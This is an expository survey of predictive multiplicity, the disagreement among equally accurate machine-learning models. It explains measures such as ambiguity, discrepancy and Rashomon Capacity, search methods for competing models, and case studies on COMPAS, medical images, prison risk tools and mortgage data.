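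Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that many developers treat cards as marketing, because the cards they read focused on capabilities and advantages over competitors. If so, developers have a reason not to mention competing models, and better templates won't remove it. A supplier that reported 20 equally accurate alternatives would tell the bank that the choice of model was partly arbitrary, and tell rejected applicants that they might have grounds to complain.

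### Cards written by language models

Language models could remove much of the effort of writing model cards, though effort may not be the main obstacle to better documentation. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested two tools on 48 models from Hugging Face. The first rearranges an existing card to fit the template by Mitchell and colleagues. They checked it by splitting each original card into separate facts, typically about 70. In the median card, 4.5% of the facts went missing, and only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced material.

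The second tool writes a new card from the model's files and any research paper about it. Of the 48 new cards, 26 were entirely correct, and the median card among the rest had one inaccurate section. Most errors were speculation or citations that didn't support the text. The tool reproduced plain facts better than it did the caveats and recommendations section, where a developer would warn readers about unreliable results.

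These results probably overstate how well the tools work. Toma and colleagues started with 1,000 popular models and kept only those whose cards had at least 1,000 words. Research papers were by far the most useful input. An obscure model with no paper needs a card more, but a language model would have much less information to draw on.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 2,541 sets of documents. A language model writes a card from the research paper alone, and the researchers compare that card with a reference card based on the paper, the software and the Hugging Face page. They found that models that fill in more fields are more likely to write things that the paper doesn't support.

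Zhang and colleagues made the reference cards by having three small language models write drafts and a larger one edit them. Two experts rated 100 of the results on a five-point scale. Editing raised one expert's average from 3.7 to about 4.4 and the other's from 3.0 to about 3.7. The experts' averages differed by about as much as editing raised them, which suggests that people don't agree very closely on what a good card is.

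The three models' drafts were especially similar on ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues found that this was mostly because the documents contained so little evidence on the subject.

Automatically generated cards are limited by the records developers keep. A language model could describe in plain English how many applicants got conflicting results from a bank's training runs, but only if the bank had kept the individual predictions.

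### What readers understood

Even a complete card is of little use to people who can't understand it. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, interviewed ten experts and then 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science. The researchers showed the analysts a standard card for a sentiment-analysis model, which judges whether a sentence is positive or negative.

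Almost half of the analysts couldn't correctly say what the model did. Four thought it was a more general text classifier, and one mistook a dataset for the model. Three of those who got it right weren't confident. Sentiment analysis is a much simpler idea than predictive multiplicity, so a statement about competing models and error tolerances would probably confuse many of the same readers.

Some of the problem came from the card itself, which combined text about the finished model with text about the more general model it was based on. Some analysts confused the two. All ten experts said the amount of text made the card hard to skim and doubted that a non-expert would know how to act on it. One analyst expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds.

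Crisan and colleagues then tried an interactive card. It began with a short plain-language summary and charted performance for different groups, with a warning when a group was small. Readers could enter their own sentences, define new groups, upload data and record that they disagreed with a prediction. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the standard one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

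The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because every analyst saw the standard card first and had already spent some time with the model before watching a demonstration of the interactive one. The study also asked for opinions and didn't test whether anyone chose a better model as a result. Still, the basic improvements, such as a clear summary and definitions of terms, don't depend on interactivity and would be easy to add to any card. Reuel and colleagues go further and propose showing the same test results differently to different kinds of reader.

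The interactive card helped people look for weaknesses. Fifteen analysts valued being able to add examples, and most preferred their own to the ready-made ones about sensitive subjects. Only four said that the ready-made examples could start a discussion about ethics, and two worried that more guidance on ethics and safety might make readers feel falsely secure. One of the experts thought that a model did well for a particular group, then noticed how few examples there were and changed that judgement. This is slight evidence that people can use information about uncertainty without being shown a statistical formula.

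Crisan and colleagues deliberately left out comparisons between models because they saw a card as a description of one model. Yet one analyst imagined opening six or seven cards at once to rule out unsuitable models. Static cards wouldn't show where two good models give opposite answers, but an interactive card could, by running a sentence the reader enters through several models.

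## Measures of disagreement among equally accurate models

Model A and Model B, the two lending models in the earlier example, disagree about four applicants out of ten. That one number is enough for two models, but with a hundred equally accurate models, the bank could measure disagreement in several ways. It could count the applicants whose decision would change under at least one of the other models, or the decisions that would change if it switched to one particular alternative. It could also measure how evenly the models split on a single applicant. Researchers have defined measures for all of these, and they can give very different results for the same models.

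### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different prediction from the baseline, h₀:

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max_h 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of people, xᵢ is the information about person i, and 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The maximum covers all competing models, so a person counts as soon as one of them disagrees with the baseline. Discrepancy uses the same ingredients in a different order:

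discrepancy = max_h (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

When a bank has several acceptable models for assessing applicants, ambiguity is the share of applicants whose decision depends on which model the bank chose. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the bank replaced its model with a single other acceptable model. Discrepancy can't exceed ambiguity, because every applicant whose decision changes under that one model also counts towards ambiguity.

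Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 data points and two features, each either 0 or 1. The correct label is positive when exactly one feature is 1.

| Features | Points | Correct label | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | − | − | − | − | + (wrong) |
| (0, 1) | 25 | + | + | + | − (wrong) | + |
| (1, 0) | 25 | + | + | − (wrong) | + | + |
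| (1, 1) | 25 | − | + (wrong) | − | − | − |

All four models are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. No linear classifier can get all four rows right. The best get three right, and there are four ways to do that, so each model in the table is 75% accurate.

If model a is the baseline and the error tolerance, ε, is zero, each other model is wrong on a different row from model a. It therefore disagrees with model a on two rows, or 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. But model d disagrees with model a on the first row, model c on the second, model b on the third, and all three on the last. For every point, at least one competing model disagrees with model a, so ambiguity is 100%. The results are the same whichever model is the baseline.

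### How accuracy limits discrepancy

Because two models disagree about a person only when exactly one of them is wrong, adding their error rates counts each disagreement once, but it also counts twice the people whom both models get wrong. So

share with different predictions = error(h₀) + error(h) − 2 × (share both get wrong)

The last term can't be negative, and a competing model's error rate is at most error(h₀) + ε. This gives the limit that Marx and colleagues prove:

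discrepancy ≤ 2 × error(h₀) + ε

In the 100-point example, the limit is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, which equals the discrepancy. The example reaches the limit because no two models make the same mistake. Discrepancy is lower when models share many of their errors.

Accuracy doesn't limit ambiguity in this way. *Rashomon Capacity* gives the example of 1,000 cases and a tolerance of 0.001, which allows one error. Suppose the baseline is perfect, and the class of models is flexible enough to contain, for each case, a model that gets only that case wrong. Ambiguity is then 100%, although every model is at least 99.9% accurate and replacing the baseline with any of the others would change only one prediction. A provider that reported only one of these figures could make the problem look trivial or alarming.

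### Results for people facing trial or leaving prison

Marx and colleagues found ambiguity of 4% to 53% on eight American datasets at a one-point tolerance. Each dataset has between 5,380 and 114,522 records, and the models were linear classifiers that predicted whether someone would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. These outcomes are hard to predict. Even the baseline models, fitted to make as few errors as possible, misclassified 31% to 38% of the training cases.

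One of the datasets, compas_arrest, comes from records that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016 while investigating COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing the risk of reoffending. Ambiguity was 44%, meaning that at least one competing model changed the prediction in nearly half of cases. Discrepancy was 17%, so no single competing model changed more than about one prediction in six. The theoretical limit on discrepancy was about 66%, so the models must have shared many of their errors.

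The researchers measured the conflicts on the training data, but overfitting alone does not seem to explain them. The model that changed the most predictions there also changed 15.1% of predictions on separate test data, where its error was 34.5%, compared with 33.4% for the baseline.

The choice of model can also affect a larger share of one group than another. In compas_violent, a related dataset about arrests for violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans received conflicting predictions at the one-point tolerance, compared with 37.2% of Caucasians. An overall figure would hide this gap, just as overall accuracy can hide differences in error rates. These percentages don't show which group would benefit from a different model.

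### Measuring disagreement about one person

Ambiguity and discrepancy describe a whole dataset, so they are of limited use to a loan officer deciding one application. Ambiguity also doesn't distinguish between a person for whom one model in a thousand gives a different prediction and a person for whom the models are evenly split.

The conflict ratio, which Frohnapfel and colleagues propose for use under the AI Act, separates these cases. If n₁ models predict yes and n₀ predict no, then

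conflict ratio = min(n₀, n₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

If 80 of 100 lending models would approve an applicant and 20 would refuse, the ratio is 0.20. The calculation doesn't use the true outcome, so a bank can do it for a new applicant.

Frohnapfel and colleagues use δ-ambiguity (delta-ambiguity) to summarize these ratios across a dataset. It is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen threshold δ. When δ is 0, this equals ordinary ambiguity. When δ is 0.4, it includes only people over whom the models split more evenly than 60 to 40.

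In the 100-point example, three models agree and one dissents on each point, so every conflict ratio is 0.25. δ-ambiguity is 100% for any threshold below 0.25 and 0% for any threshold at or above it. The majority is right about every point, so an ambiguity of 100% does not necessarily mean that the models are useless.

Self-consistency is based on pairs of models. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define it as the probability that two models agree about a person when the same procedure trains them on different samples of data. They estimate it by training B models on resampled versions of one training set. If B₀ of the models predict no and B₁ predict yes,

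self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

For the applicant whom 80 of 100 models would approve, this is 1 − 3,200/9,900, or about 0.68. The scale runs from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree.

For a fixed set of models, self-consistency can be calculated from the conflict ratio, but the two measures were designed for different sets. Frohnapfel and colleagues include only models that meet an accuracy threshold, whereas Cooper and colleagues include every model their training procedure produces. Cooper and colleagues' version is suited to testing whether a decision depended on which past cases happened to be in the training data.

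In one demonstration, Cooper and colleagues trained 100 simple models on resampled COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but for another person the predictions were evenly split. The researchers then trained 101 random forests, models that combine many decision trees, and repeated the experiment with ten different divisions of the data. About half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 0.5, so which prediction a person got was close to random.

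In this experiment, self-consistency was practically the same across racial groups. This doesn't contradict the large gap in compas_violent, because the two studies measured different things. Marx and colleagues looked for any conflict among linear models, while Cooper and colleagues measured how often random forests agreed. Cooper and colleagues did find a gap in Old Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, where predictions were less consistent for men than for women. An unequal burden is clearly possible, but one measure on one dataset can't show whether it exists elsewhere.

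### Measuring the distance between scores

The measures so far use only yes-or-no predictions. If the bank's threshold is 0.7 and two models score an applicant at 0.72 and 0.66, these measures treat the models as completely opposed, even though their risk estimates are close. Moving the threshold to 0.6 would remove the conflict without changing either model.

Rashomon Capacity, the measure that gave Hsu and Calmon's paper its title, uses the scores themselves. For one person it is

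capacity = 2^C, where C = max_w min_q Σⱼ wⱼ D(pⱼ ‖ q)

Each pⱼ is the set of probabilities that model j gives to the possible outcomes, such as 0.72 for repayment and 0.28 for default. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ × log₂(pₖ / qₖ)

The calculation assigns the models weights wⱼ that sum to 1 and finds the central set of probabilities q with the smallest weighted average distance from the models. It then chooses the weights that make this distance as large as possible. Raising 2 to the power of this maximum distance gives a number from 1, when all models give identical scores, to the number of possible outcomes, which is 2 for a loan. The name comes from information theory, where C is the capacity of a communication channel.

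One of the examples in *Rashomon Capacity* has two models that give the first outcome probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10. The weights that maximize the distance are about 0.49 and 0.51, and the centre is then about 0.4675 for the first outcome and 0.5325 for the second. The distances are

D₁ = 0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.4675) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.5325) ≈ 0.459

D₂ = 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.4675) + 0.90 × log₂(0.90/0.5325) ≈ 0.459

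Both models are equally far from the centre, so C is 0.459 and the capacity is 2^0.459, or about 1.37. This seems low for two models that nearly contradict each other, and the paper acknowledges that large score differences can produce values that look small. For the scores of 0.72 and 0.66, the capacity is about 1.002.

Replacing each score with the decision it leads to, so that the probabilities become 0 or 1, gives a capacity of 2 in both cases. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting results for both scores and decisions, and I think they are right. An applicant with a score of 0.66 still doesn't get the loan, but a loan officer who knows the models nearly agree can treat the case as borderline. If the scores were 0.85 and 0.10, the officer would have much more reason to doubt that the models could assess the application at all.

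For a yes-or-no question, the capacity depends only on the highest and lowest scores, regardless of how many models there are. This makes it a good measure of how far apart acceptable scores can be, but it doesn't indicate whether the extreme scores are typical.

### Which question each measure answers

The last column applies each measure to the four models in the 100-point example.

| Measure | Covers | Question | Result |
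|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A dataset | How many people could get a different prediction from some competing model? | 100% |
| Discrepancy | A dataset | How many predictions could change if the developer switched to one competing model? | 50% |
| δ-ambiguity | A dataset | For how many people is the dissenting minority larger than a chosen size? | 100% if δ is below 0.25, otherwise 0% |
| Conflict ratio | One person | How large is the dissenting minority? | 0.25 for every point |
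| Self-consistency | One person | How likely are two models to agree? | 0.5 for every point |
| Rashomon Capacity | One person | How far apart can the models' scores be? | 2 for every point, using decisions |

A bank deciding whether to replace its model would find discrepancy most useful. A regulator concerned with how many applicants might have grounds to complain would probably want ambiguity, preferably with δ-ambiguity at a few thresholds to show how serious the disagreements are. A loan officer needs one of the measures for individual applicants.

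### Why the set of models matters

Adding a competing model can increase ambiguity but never reduce it, because a person counts as soon as one competing model gives them a different prediction, however many others agree. An estimate from a search that finds only some of the competing models is therefore a lower bound.

Frohnapfel and colleagues measured this effect on a version of the COMPAS data. An algorithm that lists every sufficiently accurate decision tree of a certain simple type found more than 2 million, with an ambiguity of 52%. When they instead trained models in the ordinary way and kept 500 good ones, ambiguity was 44%. (Marx and colleagues also got 44%, but for linear models, so the match is a coincidence.) The 500 models came fairly close to the full set's ambiguity, but a supplier that trained only three might find hardly any and look better than a more careful competitor.

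The conflict ratio can rise or fall as models are added. Suppose five of ten models would approve an applicant and five would refuse, giving a ratio of 0.5. If the bank adds 90 slight variations of one approving model, five of 100 models would refuse, and the ratio falls to 0.05. The applicant is the same, and ambiguity does not change.

With real sets of models, measures of disagreement also depend on how much weight each model gets. In a complete list of 2 million trees, each tree counts equally, even if a developer would almost never end up with it. Ordinary training tends to produce some models much more often than others, so those models get more weight. Weighting models by how often training produces them seems better for estimating what would probably have happened to an applicant if the bank had trained its model again. The complete list is better for finding out whether any acceptable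 model would have approved the loan. Self-consistency, the chance that two models agree, also depends on how someone picks the models.

### Disagreement and shared errors in medical images

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* measured disagreement among models on five kinds of medical image, using four neural network designs for each. The researchers trained 50 models for every combination, or 1,000 in all, changing only the random starting weights of the final layer. The share of cases for which the 50 models did not all make the same prediction ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

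The ultrasound result comes from only 546 training images and 156 test images, compared with 11,959 and 3,421 for blood cells. The researchers counted models as equally good when their confidence intervals overlapped, and small test sets have wide intervals. For the ultrasound models behind the 50% figure, the best test error was 7.1%, and any model with an error below 17.9% counted as equally good. This tolerance is far looser than the one percentage point used by Marx and colleagues, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

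On average, two of these ultrasound models chosen at random agreed on 89.4% of the images. Although half of the images were open to dispute, switching from one model to another would typically change only about one diagnosis in ten. A hospital that saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge the problem.

The study also compared a small version of one network design with a version that had nearly four times as many parameters. The larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate on both ultrasounds and OCT scans (images of the retina). The share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 points for ultrasounds and 9.9 points for OCT scans. Accuracy and agreement hardly changed on the other three kinds of image. Making models more accurate can therefore reduce disagreement, although making them larger isn't enough by itself.

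Chest X-rays show the danger of relying on agreement. With one network design, two models disagreed about only 2.7% of predictions on average, yet even the best model was wrong 16.4% of the time. The earlier formula for disagreement shows that a typical pair must both have been wrong in at least

(16.4% + 16.4% − 2.7%) / 2 ≈ 15%

of predictions. Most of each model's errors were therefore errors that other models made too. A clinician who took their agreement as confirmation would often be wrong to do so.

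Measures of disagreement can't detect errors that all the models share, because they don't compare predictions with true outcomes. Cooper and colleagues note that this can also be an advantage. If past decisions were discriminatory, the recorded outcomes may be biased, and a measure that ignores them doesn't treat them as correct. But biased training data can still lead every model to the same bad prediction. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a system that sends only inconsistent cases to a human expert may miss errors on which the models agree.

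### A prison risk tool in Catalonia

Equally accurate models can disagree much less than the theory allows. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied the task performed by RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They built a dataset of 17,542 releases and trained new scoring models, which add up whole-number points for features such as criminal history and drug abuse. With a tolerance of one percentage point, they collected 78 models and compared the models' predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019.

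All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of these people, even though the points they gave to each feature varied considerably. Average self-consistency was 91%. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the decision threshold.

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest average self-consistency that a set of models could have. Suppose there are K models and r of them are wrong about someone. The r wrong models each disagree with the K − r correct ones, which makes r(K − r) pairs in disagreement. Across a whole dataset, disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. If L is the models' average error rate, μ = K × L is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and f is the fractional part of μ, then

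average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − f(1 − f)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

The 100-point example has K = 4 and L = 0.25, so μ is 1, f is 0, and the minimum is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The actual value is also 0.5, so by this measure too, the example has as much disagreement as its accuracy allows. For 78 models that are wrong 35% of the time, about the test error of the study's basic scoring models, the minimum is roughly 0.54, far below the observed 0.91.

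Singh and Castillo attribute the high agreement to overlapping errors and suggest that their requirements for the models may have contributed. They required that a worse record never lower a person's risk score and that error rates be similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. These requirements exclude some models that would have qualified on accuracy alone, which was the only criterion in the earlier COMPAS studies.

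The models' agreement is reassuring evidence that their predictions are not arbitrary, but much weaker evidence that they are accurate. If the 78 models were also wrong for about 35% of people, a typical pair would both be wrong for roughly 30%. A prisoner mistakenly predicted to be high-risk would usually have received the same prediction from another model.

The finding is also closer to the earlier ones than it first appears. If the models were unanimous about nearly 70% of people, ambiguity was a little over 30%, which is within the range of 4% to 53% that Marx and colleagues found. Singh and Castillo call the disagreement limited mainly because average self-consistency was high, but that measure gives little weight to a lone dissenting model. They also examined only the 78 models that their search found. Another acceptable model might reverse the prediction for a person about whom all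 78 agree, and ruling that out would require a separate search for each person.

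## How the competing models are found

The class of models, the error tolerance and the data determine which models count as competing. The measured disagreement between these models also depends on the search method, because researchers can compare only the models they find.

Marx and colleagues' results on compas_arrest depended on how they searched for competing linear classifiers. An exact search gave 44% ambiguity and 17% discrepancy, while a quick search gave only 10% and 7%.

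### Exact search by integer programming

The weights in a linear classifier can take infinitely many values, so nobody can test every classifier. Marx and colleagues instead write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, those unknowns are 0 or 1, depending, for example, on whether a new model agrees with the baseline about a particular person.

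To find discrepancy, a standard solver looks for the weights that

minimise Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) = h₀(xᵢ)], subject to error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

The result is the acceptable model that agrees with the baseline about the fewest people, so comparing the two gives the discrepancy.

Ambiguity takes a separate search for each person. For person i, the solver finds gᵢ, the most accurate linear classifier that gives this person the opposite prediction from the baseline. If gᵢ is accurate enough to count as a competing model, the person's prediction depends on the choice of model:

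ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[error(gᵢ) ≤ error(h₀) + ε]

Because gᵢ doesn't depend on the tolerance ε, one round of searches gives the ambiguity at every tolerance. For one person in compas_arrest whom the baseline predicted would be arrested again, the search found a model that predicted the opposite. That model had the same training error (32.7%) and test error (33.4%) as the baseline and made the same prediction for almost everyone else.

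While it runs, the solver tracks the best model found so far and a proven limit on how good any model could be. If the best model reaches that limit, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the model's score and the limit still give a range for ambiguity or discrepancy. Marx and colleagues allowed six hours per dataset for each of the three stages (baseline, discrepancy and ambiguity) on a computer with 16 GB of memory. These computing requirements are modest, but the method covers only linear classifiers.

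For the quick search, Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear classifiers by logistic regression, varying only the penalties on large weights. The exact search covered the same class of models, so the quick one failed because its 1,100 models were too alike. The quick search also used a slightly different baseline, but that probably explains little of the gap. They conclude that a quick search can detect predictive multiplicity but can't rule it out.

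### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of questions about a case and ends at a "leaf", which gives the prediction. If every feature is a yes-or-no question, there are only finitely many trees, though far too many to test one at a time. The TreeFARMS algorithm, from *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), lists all the good ones. It scores a tree by

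error + λ × number of leaves

where λ is a penalty for complexity. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf must correct at least 1% of the cases to pay for itself. This keeps the trees small. The algorithm can also abandon a half-built tree, along with everything that could grow from it, as soon as even the best way of finishing it would score too badly. The trees that remain are the complete set.

The paper compared TreeFARMS with methods that sample trees. The sampling methods kept finding the same trees, and most of what they found was outside the set. But TreeFARMS's guarantee applies only to small trees with yes-or-no features. A bank would have to turn income into questions such as "above $40,000?", which would lose information.

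In *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, Li, Barnard and Deng present a sampler that works for any class of model and needs up to about 100 times fewer models than exhaustive methods. They judged it by how well it captures the range of explanations found across good models. A sample chosen for varied explanations could still miss many conflicting predictions.

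### Retraining many times

For neural networks, random forests and most other models that providers sell, complete search isn't feasible. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend what they call the ad hoc approach:

1. Find the most accurate model by cross-validation and use it as the reference.
2. Train many more models with different settings, random seeds and versions of the training data.
3. Keep those whose test accuracy is within ε of the reference.
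4. Run all of these models on each person and calculate the conflict ratio.

The paper checks this method against TreeFARMS on three datasets. On COMPAS, the current version of the paper reports 48% ambiguity for 500 retrained trees, compared with 52% for the complete set. An earlier version reported 44% for the retrained trees. On the other two datasets, which cover student dropout and incomes in the European Social Survey, the retrained trees also came close but showed somewhat less ambiguity than the complete set.

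This is much better than the quick search by Marx and colleagues, which found less than a quarter of the true ambiguity with twice as many models. One likely reason is that Frohnapfel and colleagues also varied the training data, but the two studies used different kinds of model, so the comparison can't prove this. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to more complex models. Researchers could check the method on small trees only because a complete list of the competing models exists, and nobody has such a list for neural networks.

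Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that a conflict ratio of zero may mean only that the search missed the models that would produce a different decision in the case.

### Resampling the training data

To test how much the training data matter, Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial problem with a known answer. They drew points from four clusters. One contained only 0s and another only 1s. The other two, one of 0s and one of 1s, overlapped exactly, so the labels of half the points could be predicted no better than chance. The correct conflict ratio is 0.5 for these points and 0 for the rest.

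| Training data for each tree | Trees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same 8,000 points | 10,000 | Far too little disagreement |
| 800 points drawn with replacement from the 8,000 | 200 | Close to the correct ratios, except that it missed some of the most even splits |
| 800 points drawn with replacement from the 8,000 | 10,000 | Much the same |
| 8,000 new points | 10,000 | Recovered the correct ratios |

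Two hundred trees trained on resampled data did better than 10,000 trees all trained on the same data. Trees trained on identical points tend to fit the same chance patterns, however many there are.

The experiment may slightly understate how well changing the settings works. The main setting varied was the tree's maximum depth, from 1 to 700 levels. A tree normally stops growing once it has separated its training points by label, so most of those limits probably produced nearly the same tree. Changing the settings could matter more for a neural network.

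The second experiment used data on Californians from the American Community Survey to predict whether someone has a job. The researchers trained each tree on 7,000 people, the point at which more data stopped improving accuracy. The correct conflict ratios for this data are unknown, so they could only compare the methods with one another. Training the trees on one fixed sample revealed fewer conflicting cases than the best methods did. Resampling people and adding noise to their features each worked about as well as drawing new samples, while leaving out random features worked less well.

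Resampling found more people with a conflict ratio above 0.4 than new samples did. A resampled dataset contains duplicates, so each model is trained on fewer distinct people than the deployed model would be, and may be less stable. A provider that relied on resampling could therefore somewhat overstate how many cases are evenly split.

### A tolerance of ten points

Frohnapfel and colleagues used an error tolerance of ten percentage points for decision trees in these experiments and two points for other classes of model. Ten points is a large tolerance. The best tree on the employment data was 77.6% accurate, so a tree with 67.6% accuracy would also have qualified. Always guessing the more common answer would be 53.1% accurate, so the best tree beat guessing by 24.5 points, while the weakest acceptable tree would beat it by only 14.5.

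A tree that has lost 40% of the best tree's advantage isn't a serious rival to it. If the only lending models that would approve an applicant were this much worse, the applicant would have little reason to call the refusal arbitrary. The experiment is still a fair comparison of ways to vary the data, because every method had the same tolerance, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how many people would get conflicting predictions from equally accurate models.

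The loose tolerance is easier to justify in the artificial problem. Half of the points have labels set by coin toss, so no model's expected accuracy on new points can exceed roughly 75%. The best tree scored 78.2%, almost certainly because it was the luckiest of thousands of trees tested on the same 2,000 points. A two-point tolerance would have set the cutoff at 76.2%, which a tree could reach only by luck. It would be better to choose the reference model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another, which would make a tighter tolerance reasonable.

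### Choosing ε

Marx and colleagues suggest making ε large enough that the set probably includes whichever model would perform best in deployment. How large ε must be depends on how precisely the test measures accuracy.

Suppose a bank tests two models on the same 1,000 past loans. They disagree about 170 applicants, and the first model is right about 90 of these and the second about 80. The first is therefore one point more accurate. If d is the share of cases on which the models disagree and Δ is the difference in accuracy, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

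1.96 × √((d − Δ²)/n) = 1.96 × √((0.17 − 0.0001)/1,000) ≈ 0.026

The true difference could be from 3.6 points in favour of the first model to 1.6 points in favour of the second, so this test doesn't show which is better. The bank would need about 6,500 loans to distinguish a one-point lead from chance. If the models disagreed about only 2% of applicants, the margin of error would be 0.9 points and 1,000 loans would be just enough. The more two models disagree, the harder they are to rank and the more the choice between them matters to applicants.

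*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* criticises fixed tolerances such as 1% as ad hoc and instead sets ε with a statistical test for each task. The test distinguished only two of the 1,000 medical models in the main experiments from the best model in their group, even though accuracy varied by up to 16 points within one group. Models that did well on the validation data, which developers use to choose between candidates, often did poorly on the test data. The model whose settings the researchers had tuned did not stand out from the others.

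This approach helps a provider acknowledge what the data can't show, but failing to find a difference between two models doesn't prove that they are equal. A provider with a small test set would also have a loose tolerance, as happened with the breast ultrasounds, but could tighten it by collecting more test cases.

*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) treats this more carefully when the list of candidate models is fixed in advance. At a chosen level of confidence, its method gives an inner set that contains only true competing models and an outer set that contains all of them. This holds for every ε at once. If the inner set is small and the outer set is large, the data leave it unclear which models are competing.

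*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025), which is about choosing which cases to label next, uses a different rule. It widens the set as long as the average held-out accuracy of the models in it keeps rising. In its example, the widening stopped at ε = 0.016. That rule makes sense for building a good committee of models, but a competing model that lowers the committee's average could still be one that a bank might have deployed.

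How much accuracy a bank should be willing to give up for a simpler or fairer model is a matter of judgement that none of these rules can settle. Since the exact method gives ambiguity at every tolerance, a provider can at least plot ambiguity against the tolerance ε. Readers should know if ambiguity jumps from 10% to 40% when ε rises from half a point to one point.

### If past borrowers had acted differently

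*Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) keeps the same people in the training data and changes their recorded outcomes, whereas resampling changes which people are included. A past borrower who had a 72% chance of repaying appears in the bank's records as having either repaid or defaulted. If a few such borrowers had been luckier or unluckier, the bank would have trained a different model.

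The bank can't make the same loans again, so George and colleagues simulate the outcomes. They train a model on the real outcomes and use its probabilities to draw a simulated outcome for each person. Then they train a new model on the simulated outcomes and repeat the process many times. The variance of a person's scores across the new models is that person's "regret".

For logistic regression, they show that regret is highest for people whose probabilities are near 50% and for those who resemble few others in the data. In a simple case where n people have identical features that nobody else shares, it is approximately

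regret ≈ p(1 − p)/n

With p = 0.72 and n = 100, the variance is about 0.002, so the standard deviation is about 4.5 percentage points. A score of 0.72 could easily have come out below the bank's threshold of 0.7. With 10,000 such people, the standard deviation would be less than half a percentage point.

A weakness of the procedure is that the invented outcomes come from the model whose reliability is in doubt. If a model gave only probabilities of 0 or 1, the outcomes would be the same every time, and everyone's estimated regret would be zero. On three datasets where George and colleagues had set the true probabilities themselves, the estimates generally followed the true regret, but estimates for individuals could vary widely. In the largest dataset, from a bank's telemarketing campaign, the procedure usually underestimated regret for the people whose regret was highest.

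They also applied it to about 13 million American home loans from the mortgage company Fannie Mae, using a model that predicted whether a borrower would fall 30 days behind. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, which is a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The highest value was 0.022, or about 15 percentage points. Borrowers who had actually fallen behind were more likely to have high regret. A small lender's scores would probably be less stable, since it has far fewer loans to learn from.

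George and colleagues count every model that the procedure produces, whether or not it is as accurate as the original. They argue that if the procedure justified the first model, it justifies the others equally. This avoids choosing ε, but some of the disagreement may come from models that a bank would have rejected after testing.

### Random choices during training

Training a neural network involves chance, even with fixed data and settings. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of this randomness: the network's initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They trained groups of 100 networks in which only one source varied, and other groups in which all three did.

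On three datasets of numerical measurements, changing the initial weights generally caused the most disagreement. It also produced the widest spread of accuracy, so fewer of those networks were within a given distance of the best accuracy. Changing the order of the training examples or the dropout usually left more competing networks, but they disagreed less. The number of competing models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. A provider that changed only the order of the training examples could collect many competing models that disagree little.

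Results also depended on the task. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that the networks classified with about 86% accuracy. It was mostly below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures on which they were about 93% accurate. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity levelled off at a moderate tolerance, so admitting more networks barely increased it.

### When a provider updates its model

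Many providers retrain their models regularly, so an applicant can encounter two competing models. Predictive churn is the share of people whose prediction changes when a new model replaces the old one. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. Churn could be as low as 1% if the new model only corrects old mistakes, or as high as 19% if the two models make entirely different mistakes.

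Researchers simulated model updates on three datasets about income, credit and mortgages. For a large update, they trained one network on half of the data and the next on all of it. This changed 4% to 6% of predictions for ordinary networks. For a small update, they trained the first network on 95% of the data, and 0.7% to 3% of predictions changed.

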